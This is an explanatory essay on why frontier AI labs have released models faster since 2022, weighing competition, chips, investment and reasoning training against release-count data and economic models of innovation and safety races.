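# Why AI models have been released faster since 2022: competition, chips, money and new training methods

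## What needs explaining, and the four candidate causes

A large language model is a program that learns from a large collection of text and can then answer questions and write prose or computer code. The few companies whose models are at or near the best available at the time are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab makes progress by replacing its models. It trains a new one, gives it a new name or number, and offers it to the public.

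AI labs used to release major models rarely. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 almost three years later, in March 2023. On 30 November 2022 it also released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that more than a million people tried within five days. By 2026 the leading labs were releasing a major model roughly every month. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of the year and 22 September. The average release gap (the number of days between one major release and the next) was therefore about 33 days at Anthropic and 44 at OpenAI. These are per-lab gaps. The pooled gap, which counts both labs' releases together, was 19 days. A pooled gap shrinks whenever another company starts releasing models, even if no single lab gets faster.

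The comparison with 2020 is a little unfair because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were numbered flagships, and OpenAI released other products between them, including ChatGPT and the code-writing model Codex. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto attributes part of the later speed-up to a one-time switch by labs from saving everything for a yearly flagship to shipping smaller updates. A lab that splits the same yearly progress into six releases shortens the gap between them without building anything faster.

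Even so, the fall is large. The usual explanation is that ChatGPT set off competition among AI labs. Three other explanations are also worth considering: more AI chips, more investment, and a new way of training that lets a lab improve a model without building another from scratch.

### From training to release

OpenAI documented GPT-4's development unusually well. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, describes how the work began with pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Post-training, which covers all later training, then shaped the model into a usable product. Human trainers wrote sample answers for GPT-4 to imitate. They also ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings. It then used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns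 by trial and error to earn a reward, to make GPT-4 produce answers that the second model scored highly. Meanwhile, more than 50 experts probed the model for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it before release.

The total time consists of development time and holding time. Development time is how long a lab takes to produce a model it could release. Holding time runs from then until release, while the lab tests, polishes or waits. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its public release. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes, partly because it worried that the launch would set off a race and lower safety standards. Much of that time went into retraining, which could also count as development, so seven months is an upper limit on GPT-4's holding time.

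About 33 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. Had OpenAI released GPT-4 on the day it finished training, the gap would still have been about 26 months. Pull-forward, which means releasing a model earlier than planned because of what a rival has done or may do, could therefore have shortened the gap by about a fifth at most.

Shorter holding times also have only a temporary effect on how often a lab releases models. Suppose a lab finishes a model every six months and holds each for seven months. It releases one every six months. If it stops holding models back, one or two gaps shrink while it clears the backlog, and then the gap returns to six months. To keep its gaps short for years, a lab has to finish models more often, by developing each one faster, developing several side by side, or settling for a smaller improvement each time. So if competition explains most of the speed-up, it must have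 changed how labs develop models as well as how long they hold them.

Labs seem to be holding finished models for less time before releasing them. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders compare GPT-4's seven months with about ten for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. They think labs now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, largely because of mounting competition. This is a judgement by well-connected outsiders, not a measurement. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep trained models in reserve to release when a rival advances. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that no public evidence confirms this, although the order of some releases is consistent with it.

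Labs are also not the only ones who decide how long a model waits for release. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described the Trump administration's permission as the only important question about a new model. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. The release date can also be unclear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), so anyone measuring the gaps between releases has to choose one of several dates.

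### The four causes at their strongest

The case for competition starts with ChatGPT. Several companies had language models in 2022, but none had seen the public take to one so eagerly. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Google, whose search business looked vulnerable, declared an internal "code red". From then on a lab with an old model risked losing customers, and that risk looks large today. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs earn back much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay reduces what they can earn. Competition can cut holding time directly, and it can also cut development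 time if managers move staff and chips onto the next model or decide to ship a smaller improvement sooner.

This evidence describes the market of 2026, and customers can switch models every few weeks only if labs release them that often. Fast switching may therefore be as much a result of the speed-up as a cause of it.

A more mechanical explanation is that labs have more chips. Training a model takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and a lab with more chips can finish the same job sooner or run several jobs at once. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled every ten months since 2020. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. More chips therefore let a lab try more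 ideas per month, which should shorten development time. On this view, releases would have sped up even without a chatbot craze. However, a lab may use its extra chips to train bigger models, and a model that needs twice the arithmetic takes just as long to train on twice as many chips.

Chips also have some effect on holding time, because a lab needs them to serve its users. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity.

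Money is another candidate cause. Kahn saw OpenAI documents that projected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022 and more than $416 million in spending on computing and data. Sales that low could not pay for a stream of frontier models, so outside money had to cover the difference. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Investment shortens development time by paying for chips and researchers. It may also give a lab a reason to release a finished model promptly, since a company that is raising money wants something to show investors. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story, linked the especially fast pace at Anthropic and OpenAI to their approaching stock-market listings.

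The last of the four is reasoning training, a form of post-training by reinforcement learning in which a model works through problems step by step and earns a reward for correct answers. Problems in mathematics and programming suit it well because a computer can check the answers. A lab can pre-train a model once, at great expense, and then use reasoning training to bring out a series of better versions. At its strongest, the argument is that the technique itself explains the speed-up, and that even a lab with no rivals would have adopted it. Reasoning training affects almost only development time. Epoch AI notes that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing this kind of training at the rate of that time for only one or two more years before they ran short of computing power.

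A fifth candidate has appeared more recently: AI that helps to build AI. The business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that even weak self-improvement should show up as faster releases, a claim SwiftAlerts set out to check in *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". At Anthropic, by the company's own figures, the share of AI research and development that its model Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI's help may well be shortening development time now, but it came too late to explain much of the increase in release speed between 2023 and 2025.

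### Why the causes are not simple rivals

The four causes can't simply be given percentages and added up, because they affect each other. Competition can attract investment, investment buys chips, and chips make reasoning training possible on a large scale. Investment is then an intermediate cause, partly produced by competition. Someone who credits half of the speed-up to money and half to competition may have counted the same thing twice, if competition attracted the money. Investment can also increase competition, since investors who pay for a new lab create a new competitor.

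Each link also has its own sources, several of which predate ChatGPT. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion for OpenAI in 2019, the same year that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Wired* that the company needed far more money than he had first thought. Nvidia's installed computing power was already more than doubling each year. In early 2022 an OpenAI team was using reinforcement learning to turn a language model into a chatbot. Rivalry goes back further. Kahn traces the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to a fear that Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind, would monopolise the most powerful AI. ChatGPT cannot have caused any of this, but it may have accelerated each of these trends, which is harder to measure.

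A cause may have triggered the speed-up, made it possible or kept it going. ChatGPT's timing makes it a plausible trigger. The growth in chips is a poor candidate for the trigger because it was under way years earlier, but it may still have been necessary, since a lab with only enough hardware to train one model a year can't train a dozen, however strong the competition. Reasoning training reached the public with o1 in September 2024, too late to have started a speed-up in 2023, though it could explain why the gaps between releases kept shrinking later. Labs now lose customers when their models fall behind, which may keep the pace up long after the effect of the original trigger has faded. A trigger can also matter less than it seems to if another would have come along within months.

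### Why the answer matters

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of AI by AI. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up.

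Proposals like these assume that labs hurry for a particular reason. If the main reason is that their rivals do, an agreement removes it, and even one lab's restraint may ease the pressure on the others. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to look into this, and they predicted that holding the model for a further six months would reduce the racing that OpenAI feared. If chips and training methods are the main cause, a truce would do less, because each lab would still have the hardware and the technique to finish models quickly. Limits on computing power would then probably have more effect than promises.

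An agreement could forbid early release, which would lengthen holding times whatever the cause of the speed-up. But finished models would then accumulate inside the labs, which could keep using them. Many researchers expect something like this even without an agreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what labs will do with models that can carry out AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

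## What the release records show

OpenAI and Anthropic now release major models about three times as often as they did in 2024. The time between releases across all labs has also shrunk, partly because more labs now release models. The figures depend heavily on what counts as a release, and published totals for 2024 range from 12 to 55.

### What counts as a release

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives the fullest list of releases for recent years. The month of each release comes from the company's own announcements and documentation. The list has 338 entries from January 2025 to October 2026, or about one every two days, but it covers about 40 groups of models, including small ones that are not at the frontier.

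The entries also mix main models with side versions. OpenAI has 21 entries in 2025. Seven are versions of Codex, its line of coding models, and GPT-5 accounts for three more because its small versions and its "pro" version have separate entries. OpenAI has only 12 entries for January to October 2026, almost a third fewer per month, because it released fewer side versions. Counting each new GPT version number once, it released six main versions in those ten months, up from five in all of 2025.

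Anthropic has fewer side versions, so its entries are easier to interpret. Its count rose from 7 in 2025 to 12 in the first ten months of 2026, which doubles the monthly rate. The number of Google's Gemini models went from 10 to 8, about the same monthly rate, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's fell from 8 to 5.

Kadam's list starts too late to show when the speed-up began. The main sources for earlier years are hand counts. Segreto counted 67 releases by seven labs between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The count includes only flagship text models, leaves out image and video models, and treats models that a lab launches on the same day as one release. By these rules, the average gap between releases, pooled across the seven labs, was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

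Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated analysis, counts releases much more loosely than Segreto does. It covers 223 releases from ten labs, with pooled gaps between releases of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. Its count is higher partly because it includes the French company Mistral, with 32 releases, which Segreto leaves out. The larger reason is that it has a lower bar for what counts as a release. OpenAI alone has 63 releases in Keenable's data, nearly as many as Segreto found at all seven labs together. In both analyses, the gaps shrink steeply between 2023 and 2025, to about a third of their starting length in Segreto's and a quarter in Keenable's.

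SwiftAlerts used the strictest rule of the three, leaving out point releases (small updates to an existing version), but applied it loosely enough to count GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the year to June 2026, it found six releases from Anthropic, or one every 61 days, and five from OpenAI, or one every 73 days. Segreto's figures for the first half of 2026 are 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. Some of the difference comes from averaging over a full year, but most comes from different judgments about which models matter.

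Such judgements can leave a lab's releases out of a count altogether. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both wrote in mid-2026 that Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025. Yet Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it slightly above Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk's xAI had released two months earlier. Segreto and SwiftAlerts either judged Muse Spark to be below the frontier or missed it.

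### What pooling does to the numbers

Pooling releases from more labs can greatly shorten the average gap between releases, even if no lab speeds up. Suppose every lab releases a model every 152 days. Four labs together would average one release every 38 days, and 19 labs would average one every 8 days. These gaps match Segreto's figures for 2023 and 2026.

Release rates add across labs. If three labs have gaps of a, b and c days between releases, the pooled gap is 1 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). When all the gaps are equal, this is the per-lab gap divided by the number of labs. For 2026, Segreto's gaps of 35 days at OpenAI and 29 at Anthropic combine to about 16 days. The gap across all seven labs was 8 days, so these two companies made roughly half of the releases.

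However, new entrants can't explain all of the fall in Segreto's figures. At least five of the seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek) were already releasing models in 2023. If every lab released models at the same constant rate, going from five labs to seven would divide the pooled gap by only 1.4, but it fell by a factor of almost five. Some labs must have started releasing models more often, unless the newcomers released them far more often than the established labs did.

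The same caution applies to a popular measure of competition, how long a model stays on top, because leads get shorter when more labs compete, even if each lab works at its old pace. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its ranking for about a year, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

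Leads haven't become steadily shorter, either. Keenable used a different ranking and averaged the last five gaps between one leading model and the next. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

### Gaps within single labs

Measuring the gap between releases separately for each lab avoids the pooling problem. By Segreto's figures, OpenAI's gap fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, while Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29.

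These figures still depend on one person's judgment of which models are flagships. Epoch AI's data allow a check that instead counts only the releases that scored higher than everything the same lab had released before. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI publishes a release date with each score, so the gaps between these releases can be measured. The table compares the two methods, assigning each gap to the year in which it ended.

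| Average per-lab gap, in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagship releases | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI, new high scores | 129 | 72 | 44 |
| Anthropic, flagship releases | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic, new high scores | 147 | 80 | 49 |
| Google, new high scores | 121 | 86 | 93 |

The stricter rule makes every gap longer, but it hardly changes the proportional drop at OpenAI and Anthropic, where gaps still fell to about a third of their 2024 length. Google, by contrast, set one new high in 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and had not beaten that score by the end of July. Segreto also found that Google's gap widened in 2026.

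The 2026 figures make the gaps between new high scores look a little shorter than they were, because they include only gaps that had ended. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, scored slightly lower than April's GPT-5.5 Pro, so by the end of July OpenAI had gone 99 days without a new high. The scores also have a margin of error, usually two or three points either way, so some of the highs may be noise. For example, GPT-5 Pro counts as a new high although it beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

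Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured something similar across 20 benchmarks to set the pace of a simulated AI market. For each lab and benchmark, they averaged the time between increases in the lab's best score. They excluded benchmarks with almost weekly results, because the dates of those results don't track releases. The median wait was 2.6 months at OpenAI, 2.9 at Anthropic, 3.0 at xAI, 3.6 at Google and 4.8 at Meta.

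These figures combine 2023 to 2026, so they show the typical wait but not whether waits changed over that period. A single lab improves on a given test every few months, while the pooled numbers, which count all labs together, show a new model every few days. OpenAI's mean wait was 4.4 months, far above its median, because it had a few very long waits among many short ones.

### Dates, version numbers and the thin early record

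Even a model's release date can depend on which event is counted. In the data that Epoch AI published with its study of GPT-4's lead, o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The full version of o1 has a release date of 17 December 2024, so the gap between the two models is either three days or 120. Epoch AI dates DeepSeek's V4 Pro to 24 April 2026, when the preview came out, while *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) dates it to an update on 13 August.

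A much simpler method, counting only whole version numbers, gives a much less dramatic result. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 only 13 months after GPT-5. By this measure OpenAI hardly sped up until 2026. (Segreto mistakenly gives 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives 34 because it counts from May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, instead of from June, when it opened access to the model.) But version numbers are a marketing decision, and OpenAI could have called o1 GPT-5, which would have made these intervals quite different.

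The record is even thinner before 2023, with only eight of the 223 releases in Keenable's data, although the data go back to June 2018. *Prompt Migration* (2025) puts the number of major releases at 2–3 in 2020 and 15–18 in 2024, but these figures combine labs and don't show how often any single lab released models.

ChatGPT can't have caused a speed-up that began before its release in November 2022. The release dates of OpenAI's numbered models suggest there was no such earlier speed-up. The gaps between models grew from eight months (GPT-1 to GPT-2) to 16 (GPT-2 to GPT-3) and then 33 (GPT-3 to GPT-4), as one might expect when each model is far bigger than the last.

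The trend reverses if we count the models released between the numbered versions of GPT. Obsolete points out that OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT, in January 2022. The gaps are then 19 months from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, ten from InstructGPT to ChatGPT and three and a half from ChatGPT to GPT-4. By this count, OpenAI was speeding up its releases before the public had heard of the company. But each count has only three gaps, so neither is strong evidence.

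### Smaller steps

Labs have shortened the gaps between releases partly by releasing the same improvements in smaller pieces. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that progress had felt slow because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller. GPT-5, for example, scored 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Epoch AI blamed the frequent releases for the disappointment with GPT-5.

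A separate comparison by Epoch AI found large gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its method naive because it had to use different tests for the two periods, based on which ones people cared about at the time.

The gain per release has shrunk much less than the gap between releases, so splitting progress into smaller releases can't fully explain the faster pace. Each new high at OpenAI added 3.3 points on average in 2024 and 2.2 in 2026. At Anthropic, the average fell from 4.4 to 3.1. The gains are about 70% of their former size, while the gaps are about a third of their former length.

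The case is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's best score rose by 11 points a year up to October 2024, 14 a year over the next 13 months, and 18 a year from then until the end of July 2026, even counting the weeks since its last new high. OpenAI's rate rose from 9 points a year to 13, then fell to about 10. OpenAI's shorter gaps in 2026 may therefore be due in large part to smaller improvements.

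Progress across all labs sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In another study, Epoch AI dated the start of the acceleration earlier, to April 2024.

How long people keep using a model is another check, since users have little reason to abandon one for a trivial update. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) looked at 57 models whose use in scientific work rose and then fell. With each later year of release, the time to peak use was 27% shorter and the model's useful life was 23% shorter. The result held after adjusting for model size.

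That is a real decrease, although much smaller than the yearly halving in Segreto's per-lab figures. The method may also exaggerate it, because the study had to leave out models whose use was still growing, which left only the recent models that peaked early.

### When the speed-up happened

The timing is easiest to see in individual gaps, ignoring any new high of less than one point.

The number of labs grew in 2023, but no lab quickly improved on GPT-4. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March, the same month as GPT-4, and Google released its first Gemini model in December. By Epoch AI's scores, neither company matched GPT-4 that year, and OpenAI's own updates in June and November scored no higher than the original. OpenAI first beat GPT-4 after 392 days, with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Obsolete writes that after GPT-4, new models came out almost as soon as they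 were trained. If the time between training and release did fall that fast, it had no visible effect on how often OpenAI improved its best model during the first year.

The best available model changed four times between February and June 2024, after roughly a year in which it had not changed. Anthropic took the lead with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February, and OpenAI took it back on 9 April. GPT-4o followed on 13 May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. The scores were only a few points apart, and the lead changed mostly because the two labs were now close enough to overtake each other with modest improvements.

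From September 2024 the steps became larger. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored almost eight points above GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not release better models more often, and the gaps between them stayed at about four months through the end of 2025 (96, 120, 113 and 126 days). Anthropic did get faster after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, in February 2025. Its new highs had come about four months apart until then, and the next four took 87, 75, 55 and 56 days.

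The time between OpenAI's releases dropped for a second time in 2026, with gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days between December 2025 and April 2026. The gaps have not kept shrinking since. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July and GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, 56 days apart.

Any explanation has to fit these dates. Sixteen months passed between ChatGPT's launch and OpenAI's first improvement on GPT-4. Competition could still be the cause if labs needed that long to build their next models, but if they had immediately rushed to release finished models, the effect would have appeared sooner. Reasoning training can't explain the releases in spring 2024, because the first reasoning models were months away. It fits Anthropic's 2025 releases better than OpenAI's. Whatever shortened the gaps between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did not have the same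 effect at Google, which counts against any cause that affected all three labs equally.

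## What theory and laboratory experiments say about races

Competition doesn't necessarily speed up every firm, so Google's slower pace in 2026 doesn't by itself rule it out as the cause of faster releases. Economists have modelled races between firms since the 1970s, usually races for a patent. Rivalry speeds firms up in some of these models and slows them down in others. Like the firms in these models, a frontier lab has to decide how hard to work on a product and when to release it once it is finished.

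### How rivals change each firm's effort

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race for a single prize. Each of n identical firms chooses an investment, x, at the start. This determines its success rate, h(x), which is the chance of finishing in a given short period if it hasn't finished already. A firm with a success rate of 10% a month takes ten months on average. Success rates add up across firms, just as release rates do across labs, so the average wait until the first success is 1 / (n × h(x)).

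When another firm joins a race, each firm is less likely to win, so it invests less and its own success rate falls. Loury showed that the first success still comes sooner, because the extra firm more than makes up for the cut in investment. For example, if two firms each have a success rate of 10% a month, the first success takes five months on average. If two more firms join and all four cut back to 8%, the first success takes about three months, although each firm's own project takes an average of 12.5 months instead of ten.

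In Loury's race, new rivals shorten the pooled gap between releases but lengthen the per-lab gap. A growing number of identical rivals therefore can't explain why the per-lab gap at OpenAI and Anthropic fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2026. A firm that is far ahead is an exception. It responds to stronger rivals by investing more if its success rate exceeds their combined rate by at least the interest rate. OpenAI may have been in that position in 2023, when no other lab matched GPT-4.

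The result also depends on when firms commit their money and how much of the profit the winner keeps. In Loury's model, firms commit all their money in advance. If firms can adjust their effort during the race and a perfect patent protects the winner, more rivals can lead each firm to try harder. If imitators also profit, the effect can reverse. AI labs fall between these cases because they can adjust their spending as they go, but they have no patent on a good model and rivals catch up within months.

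A race can also end early. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed that a tiny head start can make the other firms give up, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. Frontier labs clearly can, as the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found in 2005 that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations. In their explanation, equally advanced firms compete away each other's profits, so each has a strong reason to get ahead, and fiercer competition makes that reason stronger. A firm that is behind can only hope to catch up, and fiercer competition reduces what it would earn by doing so. As competition increases, more industries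 come to have a leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation slows.

Aghion's theory assumes two firms per industry and no newcomers, which doesn't describe AI. Gilbert, who reviewed the theory and evidence, traces the debate over competition and innovation back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that large firms gave research a more stable base. Other economists have built simple models that produce a U instead of Aghion's inverted U, so that innovation is lowest at moderate levels of competition. Because the models disagree, the number of frontier labs is a poor guide to how hard each one works, and how close the labs are to each other may matter more. In Aghion's theory, competition spurs innovation most when firms are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic became in the spring of 2024.

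### When to release a finished model

Pre-emption means acting early to be first. Suppose two firms can adopt a new technology that gets cheaper to adopt over time. Each would like to wait until month 12, but either could gain by moving in month 11 and having the market to itself for a while. The other would expect this and move in month 10, and so on, until going first costs as much as it brings in. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two firms, this threat leaves the first mover no better off than the second. Because the threat alone is enough to bring adoption forward, a lab may release a model early even if its rival turns out to have nothing ready.

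But if being first is worth little, both firms can wait and adopt late together. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, also found two possible outcomes when two firms consider research with uncertain returns. Either one firm invests before the other, or both wait longer than a firm with no rival would.

With three or more firms, pre-emption can make launches cluster. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) explain this with three firms in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. If coming second is much better than coming third, firms compete hard for second place, which pushes the second launch early. A firm that wanted to be first would have to launch even earlier, at a higher cost. If having the market to itself pays little more than sharing it with one other firm, no firm does this, and the first two launches happen at the same moment, which never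 happens in the model with only two firms.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that rivals make people move early. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) gave 72 volunteers an investment opportunity whose value moved up and down at random and which could vanish at any time. Each volunteer had a private cost of investing, between 50 and 80. They played ten periods alone, then 25 in groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything. In theory, someone with a cost of 60 should wait for a value of 90 or 108 when alone, depending on the settings, but for no more than about 67 against two rivals. The volunteers invested at much lower values when they had rivals. Changing how the opportunity grew and expired affected people playing alone but made no significant difference to those in groups.

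The volunteers played alone in the first ten periods and again at the end, with broadly similar results, which suggests that practice does not explain much of the change. A more important limit is that the opportunity was there from the start and nobody had to build anything, so the experiment is about holding time and has no bearing on development time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rival can change a release date. A lab has finished a model and is deciding how long to keep testing and polishing it. Week t of further work is worth 40/t, so the first week is worth 40, the second 20 and the third about 13. Each week of waiting costs 4 in lost sales. Each week also carries some chance that a rival releases first, which would cost the lab 60. The lab should wait as long as the next week's work is worth more than the expected cost of waiting that week.

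| Weekly chance that a rival is first | Cost of waiting a week | Weeks the lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 8 |
| 5% | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 2 |
| 70% | 46 | 0 |

If the chance that the rival releases first is 5%, a fifth week of work is worth 8 and carries an expected loss of 7, so the lab waits. A sixth week is worth less than 7, so the lab releases after five. If the chance rises to 20%, the lab releases three weeks earlier, giving up work worth about 31 to avoid expected losses of 48. The rival presumably makes the same calculation, so when either lab hurries, it increases the risk for the other.

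Once the rival has released, though, the lab no longer risks being beaten. It again loses only 4 for each week it waits, so it might as well keep polishing until week nine or ten. A one-time penalty for coming second therefore can't explain why a lab would rush out a model just after a rival's launch. The lab must be losing something every week that it is behind, such as customers.

However high the competitive threat, a lab can't release a model before finishing it. If the lab had planned to hold a finished model for five weeks, competition can bring the release forward by five weeks at most.

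This limit is harder to stay within when a lab speeds up for years. OpenAI's average gap fell by 68 days between 2024 and 2026, from 103 to 35. To shorten one gap by 68 days through pull-forward alone, OpenAI would have had to release a model 68 days ahead of the old schedule. To keep the following gaps as short, it would have had to release the next model 136 days ahead and the one after that 204 days ahead. Even if it had been holding every model for ten months, as it reportedly did with o1, it could not have released the fifth one early enough.

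A race can save more time than this only by changing developers' funding, staffing or priorities. These changes take months to produce a model, so their effect should appear later than the effect of any cut in holding time.

### Races in which speed is dangerous

In models of AI races, going faster can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each development team chooses once how careful to be. Wanting to finish first can lead teams to sacrifice safety.

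*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. A safe developer advances one step per round, and its precautions reduce its payoff. An unsafe developer takes no precautions and advances s steps per round, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers imitate whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

When the final prize is far larger than anything developers earn on the way, those smaller earnings can be ignored. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times sooner than two safe ones, so it is worth s times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Both do better by being safe if (1 − p) × s is less than 1, which means a risk above 33% when s is 1.5. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so imitation favours unsafe development until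 the risk passes 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% for the same s. Between 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but most end up unsafe.

The dilemma changes in a very long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize. Safe developers can then do well, and Han and colleagues found that society would gain from more risk-taking when the risk is low. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe development when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. Giving every developer the same number of neighbours on a grid made almost no difference.

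These models take the value of s as given, and that value limits how much time rushing can save. If s is 1.5, a lab that drops all its precautions finishes in two-thirds of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic cut the gaps between their releases to about a third of their earlier length. Dropping precautions could explain that whole change only if s were about 3, which would mean that precautions had once taken up two-thirds of development time.

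Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. The firms can race (go at full speed) or pace (advance together at speed g).

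If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster is lower than this, they can't sustain a joint slowdown. A firm whose rival will race anyway loses more by holding back, (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium up to that higher level of risk, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

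In this middle range, two industries with the same chips, money and methods could move at different speeds just because their firms expect different things of each other. An event that convinced every lab that the others were racing, as ChatGPT's release may have done, might then speed them all up even if nothing else changed. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a switch, and they assume development costs nothing, so their model can't show how much faster real labs could go.

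They also considered a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival can't see the capability until it is deployed, so a firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can respond. With a six-month delay and g at one half, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

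Long holding times could therefore make labs race harder on development, because none of them knows what the others are holding back. This model can't be used to tell whether competition also shortens holding times, because the firms in it don't choose the delay.

### The 2026 race experiment

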